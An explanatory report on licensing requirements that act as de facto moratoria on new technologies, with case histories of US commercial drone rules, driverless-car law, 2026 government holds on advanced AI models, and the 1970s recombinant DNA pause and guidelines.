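# Licensing requirements that work as de facto moratoria on new technologies

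## What is a conditional ban?

A conditional ban is a law or regulation that makes an activity illegal until a stated event occurs, most often a regulator adopting rules for it. Governments tend to use one when a new technology does not fit existing law and they want to keep it off the market without banning it permanently. Commercial drones, gene therapy, edited human embryos and driverless cars have all been subject to such bans, or to arrangements with much the same effect. In 2026 the United States began holding back some of the most capable AI models before it had settled how to review them.

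A conditional ban has three parts: what it forbids, the event that lifts it (the exit condition), and who controls that event. California's driverless-car law, *SB 1298* (2012), has all three. It forbids operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads, except in tests with a licensed driver seated and ready to take over. The exit condition is that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approves the manufacturer's application, under regulations the department had to write by January 1, 2015. The department has almost complete control over the exit condition because it writes the standards, judges the applications, and may require a person in the driver's seat of a car designed to operate without one.

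Who controls whether a condition is met matters as much as what the condition is. A manufacturer can work towards a condition that depends on its own effort, such as storing the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash, which the California law also requires. If the ban ends only when an agency publishes a regulation, the manufacturer can't end it through engineering.

The effect of a licensing requirement therefore depends heavily on what the law allows if the regulator does nothing. Under a strict conditional ban, the activity stays illegal. California's drafters avoided this with a clause that left existing rights to operate self-driving cars untouched until 120 days after the department adopted its rules. On a literal reading, the ban would never have taken effect if the department had written no rules. American drug law has used both defaults. According to *Certified Safe* (2024),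 a proposal for licensing advanced AI, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to block an unsafe drug under the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the agency did nothing, the maker could start selling. Since 1962, a new drug has needed the FDA's approval before it can be sold.

Unlike a conditional ban, an outright ban can be lifted only by repeal. Britain's 2001 law against reproductive cloning, for example, made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman and provided no way to apply for a licence. The United States reached nearly the same result differently. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in the 1990s, the FDA asserted authority over human cloning under its existing rules for medical products. The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Will Raise New Legal Questions* describes the result as an effective ban that Congress never passed.

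A moratorium with a fixed end date lapses without anyone deciding to end it. Oklahoma stopped issuing new medical cannabis licences in August 2022 and set the halt to run until 2026, according to the trade publication CRB Monitor (2024). Legislators can still move the date, and Montana's were considering an extension of their own halt on new cannabis shops. Oregon had a de facto moratorium, because no law declared a halt but the number of cannabis businesses already exceeded the legal caps, so nobody new could get a licence.

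An ordinary licence may read exactly like a conditional ban on paper. *Certified Safe* uses the term approval regulation for a system in which a firm may not market a product until a regulator explicitly approves it on the strength of safety experiments. The United States regulates airliners and medicines this way, and new ones keep reaching the market because applicants can find out what to prove, run the tests and get an answer. National Review's *Big Government's License to Kill Space Travel* (2024), an opinion piece hostile to licensing, argues that a licence is formally a privilege but in practice marks how far the underlying prohibition reaches. Whether that prohibition amounts to a halt depends on whether applicants actually get approved.

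### How a licence requirement turns into a halt

A licensing requirement can work as a moratorium in five main ways. The most explicit is a statute that forbids an activity until an agency adopts rules for it. California's driverless-car law would have done this without the clause that delayed its ban until 120 days after the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules.

More often, the ban is unplanned and arises because old rules require something the new technology cannot have. US aviation law assumed a pilot on board, which grounded commercial drones, and federal vehicle standards assumed a human driver with a steering wheel and a brake pedal. Such requirements outlast their reasons because an agency must generally follow the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule as it used to issue it, a principle that Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) traces to the Supreme Court's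 2015 decision in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers*. The US Transportation Department did not propose dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built exclusively for autonomous driving until June 2026, as Popa (2026) reported in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*.

A regulator can also stop deciding applications. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for cultivation or food between 1998 and 2004, although its licensing law stayed in force. This kind of halt is hard to challenge because there is no refusal to appeal.

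Sometimes lawmakers forbid the regulator to process applications. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that Congress can do this by prohibiting an agency from spending money on a particular action. Since late 2015, a clause in the annual spending laws, known as a rider, has kept the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, even though such trials still need the agency's permission.

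Finally, officials may ask a firm to wait. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers cleared by the US government. It did so at the government's request, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). When the limit ended in July, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "No such permission is required or granted". This was formally correct, because an executive order of June 2 bars mandatory licensing of AI models. But a request can be hard to refuse even without legal force. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House over an earlier hold on one of its models, but that doing so would have threatened an already poor relationship. A halt like this has no published criteria and no appeal, so a firm may not know the exit condition.

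### How a US agency writes a rule

When a ban lasts until an agency issues a new regulation, its length depends on how fast the agency can write one. The Congressional Research Service summarises the steps that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets for most federal rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and accepts public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments, and must usually wait another 30 days before the rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms may sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or skipped a step.

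The mandatory waiting periods add up to about two months, but in practice rules take years. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Those 16 rules were not a representative sample, and GAO described its information as limited, but other counts also give averages of more than two years. *Public Citizen*, a Safety+Health article on a tally by the advocacy group of that name, gives an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules and 3.8 years for those that agencies finished in 2016. Workplace safety standards are notoriously slow, and OSHA, the federal agency responsible for them, took more than seven years on average to develop each one between 1981 and 2010, and 19 years for the slowest, according to *GAO Says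 OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012).

Much of the delay comes from steps that the 1946 act never mentioned. The White House reviews significant rules before the agency can propose them and again before it can finalize them, and the most expensive rules need an analysis showing that the benefits justify the costs. The act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis, but *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley 2016) describes how judges turned that phrase into a duty to give a reasoned explanation and answer every material objection. Firms that dislike a rule can flood the agency with comments, knowing that a court will check whether it answered them. New technologies make the delay worse because the agency has to estimate the costs and benefits of something that hardly anybody has used, and it often lacks the facts to answer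 objections.

If a statute forbids an activity until rules exist and a judge throws out the rules, the ban may well come back. The legal scholars Walter Johnson and Lucille Tournas, whose work The Regulatory Review describes, think such challenges will multiply under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency acts on an issue of great economic or political significance. They expect some agencies to avoid regulating new technologies at all. They worry about a regulatory vacuum, but if the technology is already banned, an agency that avoids the subject leaves the ban in place. Courts can partly remedy this by ordering an agency to take action that it has unreasonably delayed.

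In the meantime an agency may grant exemptions, also called waivers, which let individual applicants do what the general rule forbids, usually with a cap or a time limit. In July 2026 federal regulators gave one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) describes it as the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year. An exemption can give the regulator some experience and one company a head start, but the industry as a whole still waits for the rule.

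### The arguments for and against

The oldest argument for making developers wait is that they should have to show their product is safe, because they know it best and profit from it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The disaster led Congress to require evidence of safety before sale. *Certified Safe* opens with this case and compares it to AI, saying that developers there also know far more than the public or the government. The disaster is good evidence for testing before sale, but weaker evidence for a ban that lasts until developers pass tests that do not yet exist, since a single toxicity test would have caught the poison.

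Wansley makes a different argument, about timing. While regulators wait for information before acting, the industry grows, hires lobbyists and acquires customers who would resent any restriction. By the time the agency has its evidence, it has lost the political power to use it. Wansley thinks this happened with e-cigarettes and with fracking, the injection of pressurised liquid into rock to release oil and gas. Wansley proposes a temporary moratorium during which the agency runs randomised experiments with the technology. When the moratorium ends, the agency must write a rule or stop restricting the technology, and judges enforce the time limit. Wansley thinks a moratorium can also help the industry, by preventing an early, vivid accident at the least careful firm from frightening the public into permanent restrictions on everyone.

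Wansley's argument supports a much narrower instrument than most conditional bans. Wansley rejects banning new technologies until somebody proves them safe, and doubts that experiments would be feasible or ethical for catastrophic risks. Wansley also concedes that the general claim about delay and entrenchment cannot be proved in the abstract and rests on the chosen examples.

Critics argue that regulators have an incentive to delay. A regulator who approves a product that kills people will face hearings over identifiable victims, but if the regulator delays a product that would have saved people, hardly anyone can identify who died without it. Milton and Rose Friedman made this argument about the FDA in *Free to Choose* (1980), and it applies with more force to a conditional ban, which an official can prolong just by not finishing a rule. On this view the ban may never end, however reasonable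 its condition looked when legislators wrote it. A ban also prevents the experience that could show a risk to be smaller than people feared, as Wansley acknowledges, and established firms may capture the power to impose one and use it against newcomers. Wansley replies that established firms often prefer to buy their way into a growing market, as tobacco companies did with e-cigarettes, but admits that they did so when no agency could offer them a moratorium.

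Supporters and critics of conditional bans both argue from the slowness of rulemaking. Supporters argue that a technology left legal will develop faster than regulators can write rules for it, while critics argue that a banned one will be held up waiting for those rules. They disagree about which mistake is easier to reverse, and the answer may differ between a delivery drone and a heritable change to the human genome.

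Judging a particular ban requires knowing how long it lasted, measured from the day the prohibition took effect to the day an ordinary applicant could get permission, since the first exemption may come years earlier. It also requires knowing what people learned in that time, and whether the wait produced the knowledge or merely coincided with it. Another consideration is who carried on without permission (evasion) and who moved to a place with looser rules (jurisdiction shopping), though evasion is hard to count because people seldom report their own. The reason the ban ended can show whether the stated condition mattered. If a change of government or a rival country's success ended the ban without the condition being met, something else had been holding the technology back.

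## What happened when commercial drones had to wait for rules?

In the United States, nobody could routinely fly a drone for money until August 2016. The ban came from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, rather than from a law passed by Congress. The FAA held that even a small foam wing carrying a camera was an aircraft, and so needed the same kinds of permission as an aeroplane with people in it. For more than seven years after the FAA announced this policy, businesses could hardly get those permissions.

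The FAA set out the policy in a two-page notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (February 2007). Government bodies could fly if the FAA approved the particular operation. Hobbyists could keep flying under voluntary safety guidelines from 1981. Everybody else needed an airworthiness certificate, the FAA's finding that an aircraft is fit to fly, and the only kind available was experimental. The FAA had issued five of these, for purposes such as research and crew training. Holders could not fly for payment, so companies had no way to get permission for paid work.

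In the same notice, the FAA announced a safety review of a possible new category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight. Drones in this category might not need an airworthiness certificate. The rule the agency issued nine years later took roughly this approach. An FAA official told the industry in 2007 that routine flights would not come before 2011, according to the trade publication AIN (2007). Another thought the agency might need two years just to decide whether certifying drones required a new regulation. An advisory committee gave the FAA its recommendations on small drones in April 2009, but the agency did not publish a proposed rule until February 2015.

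In 2012 Congress tried to speed up the drone rules by setting deadlines in the *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* part of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act. The best-known date, September 30, 2015, was the target for bringing civil drones in general into the national airspace. The small-drone rule had its own deadline, 18 months after the Transportation Department sent Congress a plan. The plan was due by February 2013, which would have made the rule due by August 2014. The department published the plan in November 2013 and the final rule in June 2016. Because the rule's deadline depended on the plan, a late plan also gave the department more time for the rule, and the Act set no consequence for missing either date.

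### Permission for one operator at a time

Section 333 of the Act gave the Transportation Secretary 180 days to decide whether some drones could fly safely before any general rule existed. The Secretary had to consider each type's size, weight, speed and capability, how near it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator would keep it in sight. If a type posed no hazard to the public or to other aircraft and no threat to national security, the department could let it fly without an airworthiness certificate. The 180 days ran out in August 2012. The FAA granted the first exemptions in September 2014, to six film and production companies.

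Applicants filed a petition listing the regulations that the drone could not meet and explaining why the flights would be safe anyway. Many operators also needed a separate authorization to use the airspace. A 1968 regulation requires pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft, and the FAA read it as requiring the view from a cockpit, which a drone pilot on the ground doesn't have.

Under Section 333, the FAA still had to require a pilot's licence. Someone flying a camera drone over a film set needed a licence for crewed aircraft, which took at least 20 hours of flight time for the lowest grade, 40 for a private licence and 250 for a commercial one. In the preamble to its 2016 rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the FAA conceded that this requirement burdened operators without much safety benefit. Trainees learned to fly a different machine and were not taught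 what to do if a drone's radio link failed. The drone licence that replaced it cost an estimated $150 and involved a written test. The FAA could create the new licence only by writing a rule, so even quickly granted exemptions could not have removed the crewed-aircraft requirement, the most wasteful part of the system.

Early exemption reviews took as long as 215 days, according to an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general described in AIN's *IG Faults FAA Oversight of Commercial Drone Exemptions* (2016). As applications piled up, the FAA hired contractors, and in April 2015 it began approving petitions in batches if they resembled ones it had already granted. By the time of the audit, more than 5,500 commercial operators had exemptions. The audit report (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016) attributes the earlier limits on commercial flying partly to the lack of regulations.

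By then the FAA had issued thousands of individual letters that together worked almost like a general rule, approving flights similar to those the 2016 rule would allow. Companies suggested skipping the letters, and the drone maker DJI proposed that FAA inspectors routinely grant permission to anyone who met set standards. The agency replied that the Administrative Procedure Act required notice and comment before it could admit whole categories of drones. As a result, a procedure meant to protect the public from hasty rules left the FAA handling near-identical cases one at a time.

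Each exemption letter came with safety conditions, but the FAA did not check that the 5,500 operators understood them, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). An exemption showed that an operator could write a satisfactory petition and employ a licensed pilot, which is rather weak evidence about how the operator flew.

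Meanwhile 571,192 people had registered to fly small drones for fun, without a petition or a licence. They could fly the same machines as the film companies in the same airspace. When it issued the final rule, the FAA (2016) acknowledged that it had no data indicating that a risky flight becomes safer because it is recreational. Congress had forbidden the agency to write new rules for hobbyists who followed a recognised club's safety guidelines, so the FAA could not treat the two groups alike. But the FAA itself had drawn the line between paid and unpaid flying in 2007, and the ban depended on that distinction for nine years.

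### Was the ban legally binding?

The FAA's first fine for reckless drone flying went to Raphael Pirker, a Swiss pilot. In October 2011 he was paid to film the University of Virginia with a Ritewing Zephyr, a foam wing that weighed under five pounds and cost $130. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with moving vehicles, under a crane, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the FAA ordered him to pay $10,000.

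The FAA charged Pirker with careless or reckless operation of an aircraft. It did not charge him with flying commercially without a certificate, and it told the court that it was not trying to enforce its policy notices. Pirker's lawyer still asked for dismissal, arguing that no valid rule covered such a device.

Patrick Geraghty, an administrative law judge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), agreed in the NTSB's *Decisional Order* (2014). The board hears appeals against FAA penalties. Geraghty held that the 2007 notice could not bind the public. If it was a statement of policy, as the FAA had labelled it, it created no obligations. If the FAA had meant it as a rule, it was invalid, because the FAA had not proposed it first and had published it only a week after issuing it, where the law requires 30 days' notice. Geraghty also pointed out that for decades the FAA had asked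 model-aircraft flyers only for voluntary compliance. The judge reasoned that if every flying device were an "aircraft", the FAA could prosecute somebody for throwing a paper aeroplane.

For a few days in March 2014, a ruling made commercial drone flying look legal. The FAA then appealed, which suspended the ruling, according to an agency statement quoted in TheBlaze's *FAA Says It Will Appeal Court's Drone Decision* (2014). In November the full NTSB reversed it. The board's decision, *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), relies on the statute's definition of an aircraft as any contrivance used to fly in the air. The board admitted that the definition is broad but found no exception in it for models or for machines without a pilot. It sent the case back for a hearing on whether the flight had actually been reckless. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100, without admitting anything, before the hearing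 produced a verdict, according to AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015).

The board expressly declined to rule on anything beyond the definition of an aircraft, so no appeal ruling ever held that the 2007 notice was binding. The FAA hardly needed one once drones counted as aircraft. Federal statutes that long predate commercial drones forbid anyone to operate an aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate or to pilot one without a licence, and "air commerce" covers almost any flight. These statutes gave the ban a stronger legal basis than a policy notice, though relying on them fit poorly with the FAA's practice of letting hobbyists ignore the same requirements.

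### Flying without permission, or in another country

Some operators evaded the ban from the start. The FAA remarked in its 2007 notice that companies were using the hobbyist guidelines to justify commercial flights, and it charitably called this a misunderstanding. There is no reliable count of how many kept flying. Enforcement was slow and rather mild. Pirker's penalty order came 20 months after his flight, and he settled for about a tenth of the original fine. In the largest case, the FAA proposed a $1.9 million penalty against SkyPan, an aerial photography company, in October 2015 over 65 flights above New York and Chicago, and settled for $200,000 in January 2017. A small wedding-video business could reasonably conclude that the FAA would never notice it.

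Bigger companies had more to lose from a fine, so they went abroad. Google tested delivery drones in Queensland, Australia, in 2014, and its drone business, Wing, began a regular delivery service in Canberra in 2019. Amazon was testing in British Columbia by 2015, after complaining that the FAA had taken so long to approve one of its drones that the model was obsolete. It made its first customer delivery near Cambridge, England, in December 2016. Zipline, a California company, began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in October 2016.

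Delay in Washington explains only some of this. Rwanda's government wanted the service, and the country had hospitals that lorries were slow to reach, so Zipline might have started there anyway. Zipline and Amazon also made their first deliveries after the American small-drone rule had taken effect in 2016. That rule was of little use to either company, because it required drones to stay within the pilot's sight and ruled out waivers of that limit for paid delivery. Their moves are therefore better evidence about the wait for long-distance flights than about the wait for the small-drone rule. Companies needed permission in other countries too, because the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, requires a pilotless aircraft to have special authorisation from each state it flies over.

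Several governments wrote rules sooner. Australia adopted regulations for unmanned aircraft in 2002, and France issued rules for civil drones in 2012 that allowed some flights beyond the operator's sight. Early rules could still be strict. Australia required commercial operators to hold a certificate for even the smallest drones until September 2016, a month after the American rule began. The United States compares better with these countries than the companies' complaints suggest, at least after 2014. The FAA maintained that its exemptions were much less restrictive than the international standards of the time. The United States compares worse for 2007 to 2014, because Australian photographers could apply for a certificate while American photographers had no useful equivalent.

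About 40 commenters on the proposed rule called the American system slow and cumbersome and feared for the domestic industry. The most quoted estimate of the cost of delay came from the industry's trade association, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), which said in 2013 that each year's delay in opening the airspace cost the country more than $10 billion in lost economic impact. AUVSI's members would be selling the drones, and its estimate depended on how fast it assumed farmers would buy them.

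The FAA's estimate was much lower. It expected the small-drone rule to bring a net benefit of $733 million to $9.0 billion over five years, or about $150 million to $1.8 billion a year. The estimates measure different things because AUVSI counted spending and jobs across the economy and included drones that the 2016 rule did not cover. The FAA also had a reason to make its rule look worthwhile, and its range was wide because it used two very different sales forecasts. Even so, its highest estimate for all five years was lower than AUVSI's estimate for a single year. Neither total shows the deaths that the ban may have caused. The FAA expected drones to replace some dangerous work, such as inspecting towers and bridges from crewed aircraft.

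### What the FAA learned while everyone waited

Part 107, the rule that ended the wait, took effect in August 2016. It let anyone aged 16 or over who passed a test and a security check fly a drone for business, within limits. Most of those limits either predated the wait or came from Congress.

| Part 107 provision | Where it already stood, or the FAA's reason for it |
|---|---|
| Drone weighs under 55 pounds | The definition of a small drone in the 2012 Act |
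| Pilot or an observer keeps the drone in sight | The category the FAA was considering in 2007 |
| Maximum height of 400 feet, or higher close to a structure | The 1981 guidelines for model aircraft; the FAA proposed 500 feet in 2015 |
| No airworthiness certificate | Section 333 of the 2012 Act, and the argument that a light drone does less damage in a crash |
| Written test in place of a pilot's licence | The argument that lessons in a crewed aircraft do not teach drone flying |
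| Case-by-case waivers | Comments on the 2015 proposal |

The FAA cited public comments and its experience with certificates, exemptions and authorizations as the basis for the rule. But most of the exemptions dated from 2015 and 2016, so this experience came from relaxing the ban. Congress had wanted a programme of six test ranges set up within 180 days of the 2012 Act, partly to develop standards. All six were working by December 2015, ten months after the FAA proposed its rule.

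The FAA still lacked facts on some points. When ski resorts asked for looser terms, the agency answered that it had no data on whether resorts were all remote or how much air traffic passed near them. Green Vegans, an advocacy group, objected that the public could not judge the 55-pound limit without test data on what happens when a drone of that weight hits a person or a bird.

There were real safety reasons for caution. A drone pilot on the ground may fail to see a crewed aircraft approaching, and nobody can control a drone that has lost its radio link. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations warned against accepting less safety for the sake of speed, and the Flight School Association of North America wanted another 12 to 18 months of review. But keeping a drone light, low and in sight reduces both dangers, and the FAA had identified two of those three limits in 2007. The extra years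 of waiting for this kind of flight are hard to justify by anything the agency learned during them.

The FAA learned more once people were flying. It adopted Part 107 partly because routine low-risk flights would supply data for deciding about riskier ones. Its *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) then allowed flights at night and over people without a waiver, under certain conditions. The FAA attributed the change to demand and to the experience it had gained since Part 107.

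Accident figures can't show whether the wait prevented harm. Before 2016 many commercial flights were illegal, so their pilots had a strong reason not to report crashes. Part 107 introduced a duty to report serious injuries, and property damage of $500 or more, within ten days, so reports would have risen even if flying had become no more dangerous. The number of drones was also growing so fast that accident counts mean little without the hours flown. The NTSB also updated its definition of an accident in 2022 because the industry had changed. The ban presumably prevented some crashes by preventing flights, but that benefit has to be weighed against the risks of the work people kept doing from helicopters and ladders.

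### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, Part 107 did not permit operations that companies valued highly, including flights beyond the pilot's sight and flights over people. A drone that must stay in view can fly only within roughly a mile of its pilot, which is enough for photographing a roof but not for inspecting a long pipeline or running a delivery network.

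For these flights the FAA went back to approving operators individually. An inspector general's audit that ended in September 2018 found that the agency had trouble getting enough information from applicants, communicating with them and handling the volume of requests, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OIG Audit Results Released on FAA Drone Waiver Processes* (2018). Delivery companies had more difficulty getting approval because the FAA would not waive the sight limit for anyone carrying goods for payment. They flew under experimental certificates or under exemptions that Congress authorized in 2018, and some obtained the certificates that airlines need.

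The waiver process did get faster. The FAA approved 1,229 operations beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The inspector general also found that the process had improved significantly. With nearly 27,000 approvals a year, the ban is no longer a halt in any ordinary sense, though each operator still has to ask for permission. Forecasts put the number above one million by 2027, and it's hard to see how the FAA could examine that many requests individually.

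Congress set another deadline in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, giving the agency four months to propose a rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight and, after publishing the proposal, 16 months to issue the final rule. The FAA missed the first date, in September 2024. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order demanding a proposal within 30 days and a final rule within 240, by early February 2026. The FAA published the proposal, called Part 108, on August 7, 2025, a month after the order's deadline and 11 months after the statute's. After years of slow preparation, the proposal came only two months after the order. The White House pressure probably helped, though the FAA must have done much of the drafting beforehand.

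The hardest problem for Part 108 is one the FAA raised in 2007, how a drone with nobody on board avoids other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a drone in some circumstances. Private pilots who fly without such equipment would lose a priority they have always had. Exceptions would protect aircraft using airports and heliports, and those in the busiest airspace or over the most crowded areas. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on these provisions. GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

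The delay in writing a rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight is easier to defend than the delay before 2016, because these flights can't use the simple method of avoiding collisions by keeping the drone in view. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to open up emergency response, inspection and logistics, but argues that American leadership in the field depends on getting the safety design right.

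The final Part 108 rule went to the White House for review on July 10, 2026, and was still there on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The statutory deadline is December 7. If no rule is issued by then, companies will keep applying for individual approvals. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* already describe the rule as a starting point for flying at commercial scale. In August, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the FAA had begun another round of trials, covering drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

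## What did the pauses on gene transfer and gene therapy achieve?

The scientists who invented genetic engineering were also the first to call for a pause on it. In July 1974 the journal *Science* printed a letter from eleven American researchers, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining genes from one organism to DNA from another, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and can swap genes with germs that cause disease.

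In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues 1974), scientists called for a pause on two kinds of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For a third kind, putting ordinary animal genes into bacteria, the signatories asked only for careful thought, which left much of the field open. They admitted that they were acting on potential risks, with few data on actual ones.

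The pause was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Nobody had the authority to decide when either condition had been met. But the signatories also called for an international meeting early the next year, and in practice that meeting became the deadline.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On the last morning they voted on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone raised a hand in favour, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Scientists everywhere had observed the seven-month pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

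Nobody had measured the hazards by the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference. The main advance was biological containment, which means working with bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. The conference report (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*) matched four levels of precaution to four levels of estimated risk. It kept a few experiments on hold, including the cloning of toxin genes and of DNA from highly dangerous germs.

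People who studied infections already had some of the missing knowledge. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, came to Asilomar with evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, seldom passes genes to other gut bacteria. When he asked the members of one drafting panel which of them had handled germs that cause epidemics, they conceded that they had too little experience. The pause did little harm because it was narrow and short, and scientists came out of it with an agreed way of working, though they learned much less about the risk.

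### Guidelines that were hard to change

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research on June 23, 1976 (NIH, 1976). They graded laboratories from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks and showers). They also graded bacteria by their ability to survive outside the laboratory, and at the second of three levels only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive. The guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). Bills in Congress would have gone further by requiring licences for researchers or imposing a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete, but none reached a vote of either chamber in 1977 or 1978.

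The guidelines allowed some work with animal tumour viruses in P4 laboratories, but hardly any such laboratories existed. In spring 1977 Time's *Doomsday* reported that two were nearly ready and that the first "worst case" experiments would begin that summer. For this work, the seven-month pause had become a de facto moratorium of about three years.

Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The revised version took effect in January 1979. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson blames the delay partly on NIH, which had written no procedure for amending them. NIH also had to prepare an environmental impact statement, which federal law had until then mostly required for things like dams. It then held two rounds of hearings and answered 170 letters. Meanwhile, a plaintiff sued to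 stop an experiment by two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, to measure the hazard. A court let it go ahead in March 1978. The researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli*, and mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected.

The 1979 version allowed amendments after 30 days' notice, a public committee meeting and a decision by the director. NIH then loosened the rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the precautions for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work altogether. In 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money. By then few scientists thought the original fears justified. A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded in 1977 that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ, so the rules for the most common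 experiments lagged about four years behind the evidence, mostly because of regulatory procedure.

Some researchers broke the rules, and others legally avoided them. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid (a small ring of bacterial DNA) that NIH had not yet certified. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that they kept working with the clones for about a month after learning of the breach, then destroyed them. The strictest rules covered natural human DNA, which might carry unknown viruses, so Genentech, a company co-founded by the biochemist Herbert Boyer, had chemists build the insulin gene from scratch. Its bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978. The guidelines changed how the company made its first important product, but there is little sign that they delayed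 it.

### The halt in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in the middle of a crowded city. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge and an old enemy of Harvard, called public hearings, and on July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, an activist group critical of the research, says the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, but Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) says it covered all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

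The council gave the question to a review board of Cambridge residents. According to Cambridge Day, the board's seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, and none of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under slightly stricter rules than NIH's.

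The council turned most of their advice into law on February 7, 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned P4 work. It required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines, check their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and try to detect whether any had colonised workers' guts. A city committee reviewed every proposal, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

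The board had produced no new data on the hazard, but the halt ended because someone had to answer a specific question by a set date. Commercial drone operators in the United States had no equivalent arrangement for nine years. The halt still delayed some scientists. David Baltimore of MIT, who signed the 1974 letter, complained that the city forbade work that NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists borrowed lab space elsewhere until their laboratory was finished. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took some cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological-warfare laboratory.

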